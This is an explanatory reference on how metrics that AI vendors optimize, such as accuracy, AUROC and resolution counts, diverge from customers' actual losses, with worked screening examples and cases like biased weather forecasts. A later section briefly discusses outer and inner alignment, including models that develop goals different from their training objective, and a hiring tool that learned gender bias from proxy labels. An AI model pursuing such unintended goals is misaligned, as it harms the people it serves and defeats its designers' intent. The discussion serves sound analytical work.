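# Mismatch between the metrics AI vendors optimize and the losses their customers bear

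## Vendors, customers and the cost of errors

Vendors of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use numerical measures to train, select, advertise and bill for their products, such as the share of cases a system gets right or the number of enquiries a chatbot closes. These measures may track customers' losses well or badly. A hospital that uses a screening tool deals with the consequences of the illnesses it misses and loses staff time to false alarms, and the two kinds of error seldom do equal harm. A vendor can therefore improve its product's score and leave the customer worse off.

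The mathematics of the problem is older than machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces part of it to weather forecasting, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) builds on a cost model that Angstrom published in 1922. In commercial AI, though, the organisation that picks the measure is often not the one that bears the losses from errors. The vendor trains or sells the system and chooses what to optimize it for. The customer buys or uses the system and acts on its output. Many systems also judge or serve affected persons, who did not buy the system, such as patients, defendants or job applicants.

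### One tool, two customers

A hypothetical tool screens 10,000 people for a disease that 500 of them have. It gives each person a score and flags everyone who scores above a threshold. At a high threshold (setting A), the tool misses 200 of the 500 sick people and raises 190 false alarms. At a low threshold (setting B), it misses 50 and raises 1,425 false alarms. A makes 390 errors in total and B makes 1,475, so A is 96.1% accurate and B is 85.3% accurate, and a vendor that chooses by accuracy would ship A.

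Two customers want the tool. For customer X, missing a sick person is as bad as five false alarms; perhaps the disease is slow and next year's test will catch it. For customer Y a miss is as bad as fifty. This figure, the cost of a missed case divided by the cost of a false alarm, is the cost ratio. A loss table sets out what each combination of action and truth costs the customer, here with one false alarm as the unit:

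| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the person | 0 | 1 |
| Tool does not flag the person | 5 for X, 50 for Y | 0 |

A customer's loss is the cost of each type of error multiplied by the number of people it affects, summed over both types. X loses 200 × 5 + 190 = 1,190 under A and 50 × 5 + 1,425 = 1,675 under B, so A is better for X. Y loses 200 × 50 + 190 = 10,190 under A and 50 × 50 + 1,425 = 3,925 under B, so B is better for Y even though A is more accurate. Y would lose less by following up all 10,000 people without the tool than by using it under A, since that would produce 9,500 false alarms and no misses, for a loss of 9,500. The expected loss per person screened is the total divided by 10,000, which is 0.119 for X under A and about 0.39 for Y under B.

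Moving from A to B finds 150 more sick people but produces 1,235 more false alarms, or about 8.2 for each additional sick person found. B is therefore better for a customer who loses more than 8.2 times as much from a missed case as from a false alarm, and A is better below that ratio.

Customers can fill in the table incorrectly. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a loss table that came with a public dataset of German loan applicants. It assigned the bank a loss of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing a defaulter. But a refused loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so the two refusals must have the same entry. Elkan checks this by comparing two banks. One has an applicant of each of the four kinds and loses 4 units, while the other has four repaid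 loans and gains 4, a gap of 8. The faulty table makes the gap 6 because its compiler measured forgone profits and lost loans from different baselines. Similarly, following up a sick person also takes staff time, so the screening tool's 5 and 50 must be net of that time.

### What the usual measures leave out

| Measure | Definition | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all people whom the tool classifies correctly | 96.1% | 85.3% |
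| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of sick people whom the tool flags | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people whom the tool does not flag | 98% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of flagged people who are sick | 61% | 24% |
| Loss to X | Cost ratio of 5 | 1,190 | 1,675 |
| Loss to Y | Cost ratio of 50 | 10,190 | 3,925 |

Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. Flores and colleagues state that accuracy is exactly the loss, reversed and rescaled, of a customer for whom both errors are equally harmful. The two errors are not equally harmful to X or to Y. Accuracy also makes a system look better than it is when the condition is rare. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss a skin-cancer app that claims to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy", and point out that a program that always answered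 "no melanoma" could score about as well across the general population. In the screening example, a tool that never flagged anyone would be 95.0% accurate, almost ten percentage points higher than setting B.

Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value separate false positives from false negatives, but each measures only part of a system's performance, and a vendor can raise any one of them alone. A system that flags everybody has 100% sensitivity, and one that flags nobody has 100% specificity. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, a guide for public buyers, notes that "accuracy" often comes up when buyers compare bids and that non-experts sometimes confuse it with precision. It advises buyers to ask technical experts what each metric implies for false positives and false negatives.

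The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does not depend on which threshold is chosen. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people flagged at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen sick person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Settings A and B are two points on the same curve, so they have the same AUROC (about 0.91 if straight lines connect the points), and it cannot help X or Y choose between them.

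Researchers disagree about whether AUROC is misleading. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that it can be deceptive when one outcome is extremely rare. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see no grounds for calling it misleading, since it measures ranking and was never meant to reflect the cost of errors. They add that, for the same reason, no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful. Their view seems sounder, and it gives vendors little basis for offering an AUROC as a reason to buy.

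A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the people it gives a 10% chance of disease have it. Setting B flags 1,385 people whom setting A does not, and 150 of them are sick, so a calibrated tool would give that group an average probability of about 10.8%. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but anyone acting on the new figures would advise even women at extremely high risk against the more thorough cancer operation.

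### When to flag a case

With calibrated probabilities a customer can turn costs straight into a threshold. Suppose a person has the disease with probability *p*. Flagging that person costs something only if he or she is healthy, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × false-alarm cost. Not flagging costs something only if the person is sick, so its expected cost is *p* × miss cost. Flagging is the cheaper action when

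(1 − *p*) × false-alarm cost < *p* × miss cost,

which rearranges to

*p* > false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost).

For X the threshold is 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6, or about 17%. For Y it is 1/(1 + 50) = 1/51, or about 2%. If both kinds of error caused equal losses, it would be 1/2, the threshold that maximizes accuracy. Y should therefore follow up even people who are very probably healthy. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The rule also explains why X and Y prefer different settings, since the 1,385 people whom only B flags are sick at a rate of 10.8%, which is below X's threshold and above Y's.

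All this depends on the probabilities being right. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that if they are not, the customer has to use past cases with known outcomes to search for a good threshold, and search again whenever the costs change.

One customer may also need more than one threshold. In Elkan's card-payment example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%.

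Doctors differ over ADNEX by more than the tenfold difference between the two customers in the example. A common recommendation is to operate more extensively when the probability of malignancy reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% possible, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5 by the rule above. If these clinicians were buying the invented screening tool, some would need setting A and others setting B.

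### Four places where a vendor chooses a measure

A vendor can choose a different measure for training a system, picking the version to sell, making promises about that version and billing the customer.

The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the model's parameters to improve. For a tool that outputs probabilities, it is commonly log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) separates the choice of objective from post-processing, the step that turns a finished model's probabilities into advice or action. Because the two are separate, the vendor of the screening tool could train one model with no particular customer in mind and still supply X and Y with different thresholds.

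The vendor then chooses among several candidate models by testing them on data it held back from training. The measure it uses to choose may differ from the one it used in training. Flores and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely optimize accuracy directly, but often select the final model using accuracy or another measure tied to a single threshold. They used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and FAccT, which deals with fairness and accountability, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, AUROC was the most common metric. Measures that score the predicted probabilities themselves, such as log loss, were rare at all three. Research papers are only indirect evidence of what vendors do, and vendors seldom publish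 how they choose between models.

The guarantee metric is whatever the vendor advertises, promises in a contract or insures. The EU AI Act will require one for high-risk systems. Under *Article 15*, providers must declare accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use, but they can choose the metric. This applies from December 2027 for listed uses such as law enforcement and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Some vendors already give guarantees voluntarily, and insurers cover them. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, an underwriter mentions a fraud detector whose vendor commits to identifying at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. This commitment covers only sensitivity, so a detector that flagged every transaction would meet the guarantee.

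The last metric is the billing metric, the event for which the vendor charges. Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges $0.99 each time its AI agent Fin resolves a conversation. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as a conversation in which the person requests no further help after the last AI answer, so a conversation can count as resolved when the person has given up. Zendesk also charges by the "automated resolution", a request that an AI agent resolves without passing it to a human.

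The screening tool shows how a vendor's choices can conflict. Suppose the vendor selects the model on AUROC, guarantees 95% accuracy and charges a fee for each person flagged. AUROC is the same for both settings. The guarantee rules out B, the setting Y needs, but a tool that flagged nobody would satisfy it. The fee gives the vendor a reason to prefer B, which brings in 1,875 payments, compared with 490 for A. Neither the guarantee nor the fee depends on whether a miss is as bad as five false alarms or fifty.

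### Whose loss counts

The AI Act draws roughly the same lines between the parties. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider, which supplies a system under its own name after developing it or having it developed, and a deployer, which uses a system under its own authority. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* lists affected persons separately. "Customer" is a little wider than "deployer", because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for private purposes. Someone who buys a melanoma app to check their own moles is both customer and affected person, so the two losses are the same.

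A clinic and its patients usually bear different losses from the same error. A false alarm takes up an appointment at the clinic and puts the patient through an unnecessary examination and some anxious days. A miss may bring the clinic a complaint, or nothing at all if the patient goes elsewhere, while the patient may lose the chance of treatment. Suppose that a hospital weighs errors as X does and its patients weigh them as Y does. Setting A then reduces the hospital's losses by the equivalent of 485 false alarms and increases the patients' losses, as they weigh them, by the equivalent of 6,265. The vendor has a third set of costs, made up of lost sales, lost fees and payments under guarantees. In a model by Autor and colleagues, an engineer who builds a pneumonia detector could have the error preferences of the doctors who use it, the hospital that buys it or the software company that pays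 the engineer's salary.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a cost ratio assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some people find ethically unacceptable. Flores and colleagues raise a related concern about prostate cancer screening, where a miss may lead to death and a false alarm to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients would weigh these harms differently, and a single ratio hides this. Both points are reasons not to treat a ratio as a fact about the disease. They are weaker reasons for having no ratio, because somebody still has to set the threshold. A hospital that installs setting A is acting as if a miss were worth fewer than 8.2 false alarms, even if nobody there has discussed the figure.

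## Measuring how far a metric is from a customer's loss

Customer X loses 1,190 under setting A of the screening tool and customer Y loses 3,925 under setting B, but these totals do not show which customer benefits more, because that depends on what each would have lost without the tool. Meteorologists worked on the same question for weather forecasts, and their answer applies to any system that flags cases.

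### The share of avoidable loss

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out Ångström's cost model, now known as the cost-loss model. A road authority can pay C to grit a road, or risk losing L if ice forms. Without a forecast it has two fixed policies. It can grit every night at a cost of C, or never grit and lose L on the fraction of nights when ice forms, and it will choose the cheaper. With a perfect forecast it would grit only on icy nights. The value of a real forecast is the share of that possible saving which it delivers:

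value = (loss under best fixed policy − loss with the forecast) / (loss under best fixed policy − loss with a perfect forecast).

A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the fixed policy. For negative values, *decisions decisions*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, tells users to ignore the forecast and use the fixed policy.

Richardson shows that the authority should grit whenever the chance of ice exceeds C/L, provided the probabilities are reliable. This is the threshold rule from the screening example in another notation, with C/L equal to 1/6 for X and 1/51 for Y. The best fixed policy is to flag nobody for X, with a loss of 2,500, and to flag everyone for Y, with a loss of 9,500. A perfect tool would bring either loss to zero, because the loss table doesn't count follow-up for people who are sick.

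| Cost ratio | Best fixed policy | Value of setting A | Value of setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag nobody | 22% | −195% |
| 5 (customer X) | Flag nobody | 52% | 33% |
| 8.2 | Flag nobody | 55% | 55% |
| 19 | Either | 58% | 75% |
| 50 (customer Y) | Flag everyone | −7% | 59% |
| 100 | Flag everyone | −113% | 32% |

Setting A removes 52% of X's avoidable loss and B removes 33%. For Y, B removes 59%, while A is worse than having no tool. B becomes the better setting when the cost ratio exceeds about 8.2, as before. The table also shows that A is better than no tool only for customers with cost ratios between about 0.6 and 47, and B only for those between about 3 and 160.

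Both settings are most valuable at a ratio of 19, the number of healthy people per sick person. At that ratio the two fixed policies lead to the same average loss, so the customer has the most to gain from information. Richardson shows that the value at this ratio equals the sensitivity minus the share of healthy people flagged, which is called the Peirce skill score or Youden index. A vendor that advertises this index is reporting the tool's value to the customer who benefits most from it.

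The value of real forecasts varies across users in the same way. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Users with C/L near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, and users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probability forecasts for the same event were worth more to every user and helped a much wider range of users, provided that each user chose their own threshold. When Richardson fixed the threshold at 20%, 50% or 80% for all users, each threshold helped only some of them. Vendors that supply only a yes-or-no answer therefore withhold probabilities that their customers could use to set their own thresholds.

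Regret is the customer's loss with the system as supplied minus its loss with the best attainable alternative, whereas value compares the system with having no system. If the vendor ships A to Y when it could have shipped B, Y's regret is 6,265. If it ships B to X, X's regret is 485, even though B is still better for X than no system. So a customer can be right to buy a system and still have a complaint about how the vendor set it up. Flores and colleagues use "regret" for the loss compared with perfect prediction, which no vendor can supply. The two versions differ by a constant for any one customer, so they rank models in the same order.

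### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical statisticians developed their own version. Vickers and Elkin proposed it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), because accuracy measures do not address clinical consequences and full decision analyses often need data that researchers do not have. Their measure is net benefit, for which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula

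net benefit = prevalence × sensitivity − (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) / cost ratio.

Dividing by the cost ratio is the same as multiplying by the odds at the customer's threshold, the form used in the guide. The first term is the share of all people whom the tool correctly flags. The second is the share whom it wrongly flags, converted into the same unit. For X, five false alarms cancel out finding one sick person, while for Y it takes fifty.

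| | Net benefit for X | Net benefit for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | −0.140 | 0.031 |
| Setting A | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Setting B | 0.017 | 0.042 |

For Y, setting B is as good as finding about 420 sick people in 10,000 with no false alarms. The order of the options is the same as before for both customers because, as Flores and colleagues show, net benefit is the prevalence minus a rescaled loss. In the units used here, the rescaled loss is the loss per person divided by the cost of a miss, so the net benefit for X under A is 0.05 − 0.119/5 = 0.026.

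A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) plots these curves for two models that predict death from coronary heart disease within 30 years, using data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study. One model uses only cholesterol, and the other adds sex, age, body mass index and blood pressure. The larger model had the higher net benefit at every threshold, but it clearly beat both treating everyone and treating no one only between about 15% and 50%. The cholesterol model did so only between about 15% and 35%. A doctor who would treat at a 10% risk therefore had little reason to use either model. The example ignores incomplete follow-up for simplicity, so its figures illustrate the method and are not a guide to treating heart disease.

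Analysts often pick the cutoff that maximizes the Youden index, which here was 30.6%. As the doctor's own threshold moved away from 30.6%, using the larger model as a fixed yes-or-no test at that cutoff quickly became worse than treating everyone or treating no one. The prevalence was 30%, so the cutoff suited a doctor whose threshold happened to match the prevalence.

Decision curves are also useful when two standard measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison of two models that predict prostate cancer on biopsy. One had the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was partly miscalibrated. A urologist can't choose between the models from those two facts, but can by comparing their net benefit at the urologist's own threshold. However, each point on the curve applies only to people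 who give the errors the same relative weight, so groups of patients who weigh them differently need separate curves.

### Which customers a score averages over

When a vendor selects a model, it may not know its customers' cost ratios, or it may have thousands of customers with different ones. Scores that cover every threshold are averages over a particular set of hypothetical customers, so they are less neutral than they look.

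The result applies to proper scoring rules, which are scores that a forecaster cannot expect to improve by reporting a probability other than its actual estimate. Two examples are log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Flores and colleagues credit Schervish (1989) with recognising that such a rule is a weighted average of losses over decisions with different cost ratios.

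The Brier score shows how this works. Imagine customers spread evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Scale their costs so that a customer with threshold *c* loses *c* from a false alarm and 1 − *c* from a miss. The tool gives a healthy person a probability *s*. Every customer with a threshold below *s* flags that person and loses *c*, which averages *s*²/2 over all customers. If the person is sick, every customer with a threshold above *s* misses the case, and the average loss is (1 − *s*)²/2. These are exactly half the squared errors, so the Brier score is twice the average loss of this evenly spread group. (The formula that Flores and colleagues print leaves out the factor of two, which changes no ranking.)

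Few vendors have customers like these, half of whom would consider a false alarm worse than a miss. Only one in six would have a cost ratio of 5 or more, and only one in 51 a ratio of 50 or more. The estimates of real C/L values that Richardson collected are all low: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.01–0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. They correspond to cost ratios of 7 to 99.

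The choice of score can therefore change how good a forecast appears. For days with more than 20 mm of rain, which made up 2% of cases, Richardson reports a Brier skill score of 0.06 and a skill score based on AUROC of 0.65. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than quoting the long-run frequency (Brier) or ranking at random (AUROC). The forecast removed up to about 60% of avoidable loss for some users with low C/L and did little for most others. The Brier skill score averages over all users, while the AUROC score was close to the value for the user who benefited most. Richardson suggests treating the two as lower and upper bounds when most users have low C/L.

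Relying on a score can also lead a vendor to misjudge where to spend money. A weather centre produces probabilities by running its model many times from slightly different starting points, and each extra run takes more computing time. In an idealised study that Richardson describes, the Brier skill score barely improved beyond 30 to 50 runs. But when the event happened 1% of the time and most users had low cost/loss ratios (C/L), users could still benefit from several hundred runs. A centre that judged by the Brier score would have stopped adding runs far too early for them.

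Log loss averages over a different mix of customers. Flores and colleagues show that it weights each threshold *c* by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so customers with cost ratios from 1 to 10 count as much in total as those from 10 to 100. This gives customers like Y far more influence than the Brier score does. But the weighting is symmetrical, so it gives just as much influence to customers who would rather miss ten sick people than raise one false alarm.

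One remedy is to average only over the decision thresholds that a vendor's customers could plausibly use. Assel and colleagues (2017) criticised the Brier score for counting thresholds that no clinician would use, and preferred net benefit at a few fixed thresholds. Flores and colleagues responded with bounded versions of the Brier score and log loss, which average over a chosen interval, such as 5% to 20%. This seems a sensible default for a vendor that knows roughly who its customers are. However, someone must choose the interval, and customers whose thresholds fall outside it get no weight.

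### The dispute over AUROC

Hand (2009) found that AUROC implicitly averages over cost ratios, although its definition contains no costs, and that the weights in this average come from the model being tested. As Flores and colleagues present the result, it applies when probabilities are calibrated and each customer uses the best threshold for its costs. One minus AUROC is then proportional to the average loss of customers whose thresholds are distributed like the model's scores.

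Suppose the screening tool reports only three probabilities: 61% for the 490 people flagged at setting A, 10.8% for the 1,385 more flagged at setting B, and 0.6% for the remaining 8,125. On Hand's reading, its AUROC of 0.91 describes a market in which 81% of customers have a cost ratio of about 160, 14% have a ratio of 8.2 and 5% have a ratio of 0.6. These percentages are the shares of people who received each score, not data collected from customers. A rival tool with different scores would have a different hypothetical market, so comparing the two AUROCs means comparing losses across different groups of customers. Hand objected that how much it matters to miss a cancer then depends on the model.

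Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied that this dependence comes from assuming that customers choose the best threshold for their costs. If they instead flag a fixed share of cases, with every share equally likely, the expected loss falls in a straight line as AUROC rises, and the line is the same for every model tested on the same population.

Both sides are right about the customers they describe. An intensive care unit with limited beds has to take the highest-scoring patients whatever its cost ratio, and Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC for such cases when the number of places is not known in advance. X and Y can each follow up as many people as they think worthwhile, so Hand's objection applies to them. A vendor that chooses between models by AUROC is using cost ratios that neither customer supplied.

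### When one model is better for everyone

A vendor can sometimes tell that one model is at least as good as another for every customer without knowing any customer's losses. This is possible under ROC dominance, when the first model's ROC curve lies nowhere below the second's. For every threshold on the second model, there is then a threshold on the first that raises no more false alarms and finds at least as many sick people. The first model is therefore at least as good for every customer, provided that each can choose its own threshold. Small dents in the better curve do not matter, because a customer's best threshold never lies in a dent, so the vendor can bridge them with straight lines before comparing the curves.

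If the outlines cross, no single ranking holds for every customer. For example, a rival screening tool that gives only yes-or-no answers might find 80% of sick people and wrongly flag 4% of healthy ones. Its AUROC is 0.88, below the first tool's 0.91. It misses 100 people and raises 380 false alarms, so X loses 880 with it, compared with 1,190 under setting A. Y loses 5,380, compared with 3,925 under setting B. The rival is better for customers with cost ratios between about 2 and 21, so a vendor that kept only the tool with the higher AUROC would withhold the better product from X and everyone else in that range.

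Better probabilities on average do not guarantee better decisions either. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, consider a hospital with two models that are about equally accurate but disagree about some patients. An existing procedure adjusts both models until they agree, and improves both Brier scores. In their example with eight patients, the adjustment moves one patient's probability above the hospital's 50% threshold for treatment, so the hospital treats someone it had rightly left untreated, and its loss rises.

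*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows the same thing with a choice between two routes, one with a fixed cost and one whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather. The line that fits the cost data best puts the point for switching routes in the wrong place, because it gains its accuracy in conditions where the choice is obvious anyway. A line with a much worse fit gets the switching point nearly right. Both examples use models that are wrong about the true probabilities or costs. A model that had them exactly right would have the best score and the lowest loss for everyone, but vendors do not have such models.

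Calibration gives a weaker guarantee, but one that covers every customer. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that if probabilities are perfectly calibrated, no customer, whatever its loss table, can reduce its expected loss by acting as if they were different. But calibrated probabilities can still be useless. A tool that gave all 10,000 people a 5% chance of disease would be calibrated and would have a value of zero, because every customer would treat everyone the same way.

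Gopalan and colleagues also study how to measure the harm from miscalibration. The measure is the largest regret that any customer, within a standard range of losses, could suffer by acting on the miscalibrated probabilities instead of corrected ones. If arbitrary corrections are allowed, no finite sample is enough to estimate this regret. Estimating it becomes practical if the corrections must keep people in the same order of risk, as common recalibration methods do.

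### Rain forecasts with a cost ratio built in

The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, used to greatly overstate the chance of rain when rain was unlikely. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked its forecasts for 42 places over 14 months from November 2004. The channel issued a same-day forecast of 20% 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, but it rained only 18.0% of the time, and the gap was widest from April to September.

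The statistician Nate Silver described this as a commercial decision. In an extract from his article *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012), he writes that viewers do not mind when a forecast of rain turns into a fine day, but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. In a passage from his book that a reader posted on Econlib (2014), he calls the bias deliberate and quotes Bruce Rose of the Weather Channel saying that with unbiased forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble". If so, the channel adjusted its probabilities to fit its guess at viewers' cost ratio.

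Bickel and Kim, who also consulted Rose, give a more mundane explanation. Forecasters did not edit the probabilities directly. They changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software adjusted the probabilities to fit. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, and the software seems to have treated all dry forecasts as much the same. The verification data show that the forecasts were biased but cannot establish the motive. The two accounts are compatible, since a company that profits from a bias has little reason to fix the tool that causes it.

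Whatever the motive, the effect on viewers depends on their cost ratio, the number of needless precautions that would be as bad as one soaking. A 20% forecast justifies taking an umbrella at a ratio of 4 or more, but the true frequency of 5.5% justifies it only above about 17. The inflated forecast therefore doesn't change what viewers below 4 or above 17 do, but it harms those in between. If a viewer with a ratio of 9 acts on a thousand such forecasts, 945 of the precautions are needless. Ignoring the forecasts would have led to 55 soakings, equivalent to 495 needless precautions, so the regret is 450. Viewers who hate getting wet already allow for that by acting at a low probability, so inflating the forecast counts their dislike twice.

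A viewer who knew about the bias could read "20%" as 5.5% and lose less, but still couldn't tell a 3% day from a 15% day if the channel had given both the same label. Few users would know how to make such a correction, according to Bickel, Floehr and Kim's follow-up study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011). The study covered 734 weather stations from 2008 to 2010 and found a smaller average bias in the channel's next-day forecasts, about 3 percentage points in the cooler months and under 1 in the warmer ones. It also found that the channel intentionally avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed viewers would take them as an admission of ignorance. The free forecasts from the National Weather Service, a government agency, were more skilful in most of the comparisons, although they tended to understate the chance of rain.

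## When a mismatch counts as a specification failure

If customer Y ends up with setting A of the screening tool, its regret is 6,265, but this figure does not show what went wrong. The vendor may have picked A because it is more accurate, Y may have asked for A by mistake, or Y's patients may have changed since the vendor set the threshold. Only the first would be a specification failure, which occurs when an objective, even when fully achieved, leaves avoidable loss for those the vendor supplied the system to serve.

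### Outer alignment

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) separates three levels of specification. For a robot that moves a mug, the ideal specification is everything the designer wants, including that the robot breaks nothing. The design specification is the formula used to represent those wants, perhaps with penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does. The formula is at fault if it represents the designer's wants poorly, but it may be fine if the robot never learned to satisfy it.

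*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses the term outer alignment for closing the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intended goal. Inner alignment concerns models that develop their own goals, which may differ from the training objective. A later post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, has aims whose results people would accept. Maximizing paperclips fails this test because more data would not help. One reviewer of the post found the definitions confusing and asked for a version that is precise at least in a very simple model.

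The screening tool is such a model, and it shows why the criterion needs changing before it can apply to products. The criterion refers to the wrong people, since a vendor's programmers may intend exactly what they specify while the customer loses by it. "Perfect training", which the post explains as optimal performance on every case the model meets, also assumes too much. Read literally, it means the tool makes no errors, which would cause X and Y no losses whatever their cost ratios, so accuracy would pass. But real tests leave some uncertainty that no amount of data removes, and optimizing for accuracy then leads to the wrong setting for Y.

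A broader definition of specification failure would include too many tools. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) counts an AI as misaligned whenever its reward function differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. Log loss does not include customers' costs, so under that definition every tool trained on it would be misaligned, including those that serve their customers well.

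The working test below is this reference's own. It keeps the idea of judging an objective by the system that does best on it, and adds two conditions. A mismatch is a specification failure if:

1. the vendor could have known the customer's loss when it set the objective;
2. the system that does best on the vendor's objective leaves the customer worse off than an attainable alternative would; and
3. the customer cannot remove the gap by post-processing.

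All three conditions hold if the vendor chooses by accuracy and sells Y only the flags from setting A. The vendor could have asked Y about its costs. A is the most accurate setting, and the vendor could have supplied B by moving a threshold. Y cannot work out B's flags from A's.

### Arguments over the conditions

The condition about knowledge separates bad choices from bad luck. If a loss surprises everyone, nobody could have written a better objective at the time. The wording is "could have known" because a vendor could otherwise pass the test by never asking. The condition helps decide whether the vendor should have acted differently, but it has no bearing on the quality of the objective. A patient whom the tool misses is no better off because nobody foresaw it, and outer alignment has no such condition. Anyone who only wants to find and fix faults can therefore drop it. Once the loss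 comes to light, a vendor that keeps its objective can no longer plead ignorance.

Judging an objective by the best system it could produce separates a bad objective from a failure to optimize it well. But vendors don't sell that theoretical best system, and an objective with a bad optimum can still lead to a good product. The researcher Alex Turner goes further and criticises the whole strategy of capturing "what we want" in a loss function and getting the AI to care only about that, according to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. If an objective is just a tool for shaping a model, its optimum may be the wrong thing to examine.

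This is evidence against the view that an objective must copy the customer's loss. Condition 2 is weaker and depends only on how the customer fares. The main difficulty in applying it is the word "attainable", since a critic can always imagine a better tool. A fair comparison includes only tools the vendor could have built at the time with the data and money it had, and people will disagree about the borderline cases.

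The post-processing condition exists because a customer with good probabilities can apply its own costs to them. Autor and colleagues allow for this in their definition of external alignment. They call a loss function externally aligned if the model it produces, combined with a decision rule, maximizes the human's expected utility. If the customer is "the human", conditions 2 and 3 together amount roughly to a lack of external alignment.

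Internal alignment, their other term, requires that training on a loss function produce the model that does best on that function. It can fail even when the function contains the customer's true costs, as it did in their experiments with chest X-rays. Under the test, this is a training problem because the objective was specified correctly.

Condition 3 is the weakest part of the test and the easiest to abuse. A vendor could send a raw score to a small clinic that has no statistician, no records of outcomes and no idea of its cost ratio, then blame the clinic for every loss that follows. The meaning of "cannot" therefore has to depend on what the particular customer received and what the vendor could reasonably expect that customer to do, which makes the condition a matter of degree.

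### A health-risk score that predicted spending

Vendors often train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate résumés from one to five stars. Amazon wanted strong candidates but trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool learned to mark down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", which suggests that most of those hires were men. It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool.

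A better-documented case comes from American health care. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. It used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients whose predicted spending was above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For others above the 55th, the health system asked their doctors to consider enrolment.

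The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared each score with the patient's spending and health in the year it covered. Black and White patients with the same score had similar spending. At the median score, it was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A calibration check against spending, the vendor's own label, would have found little wrong.

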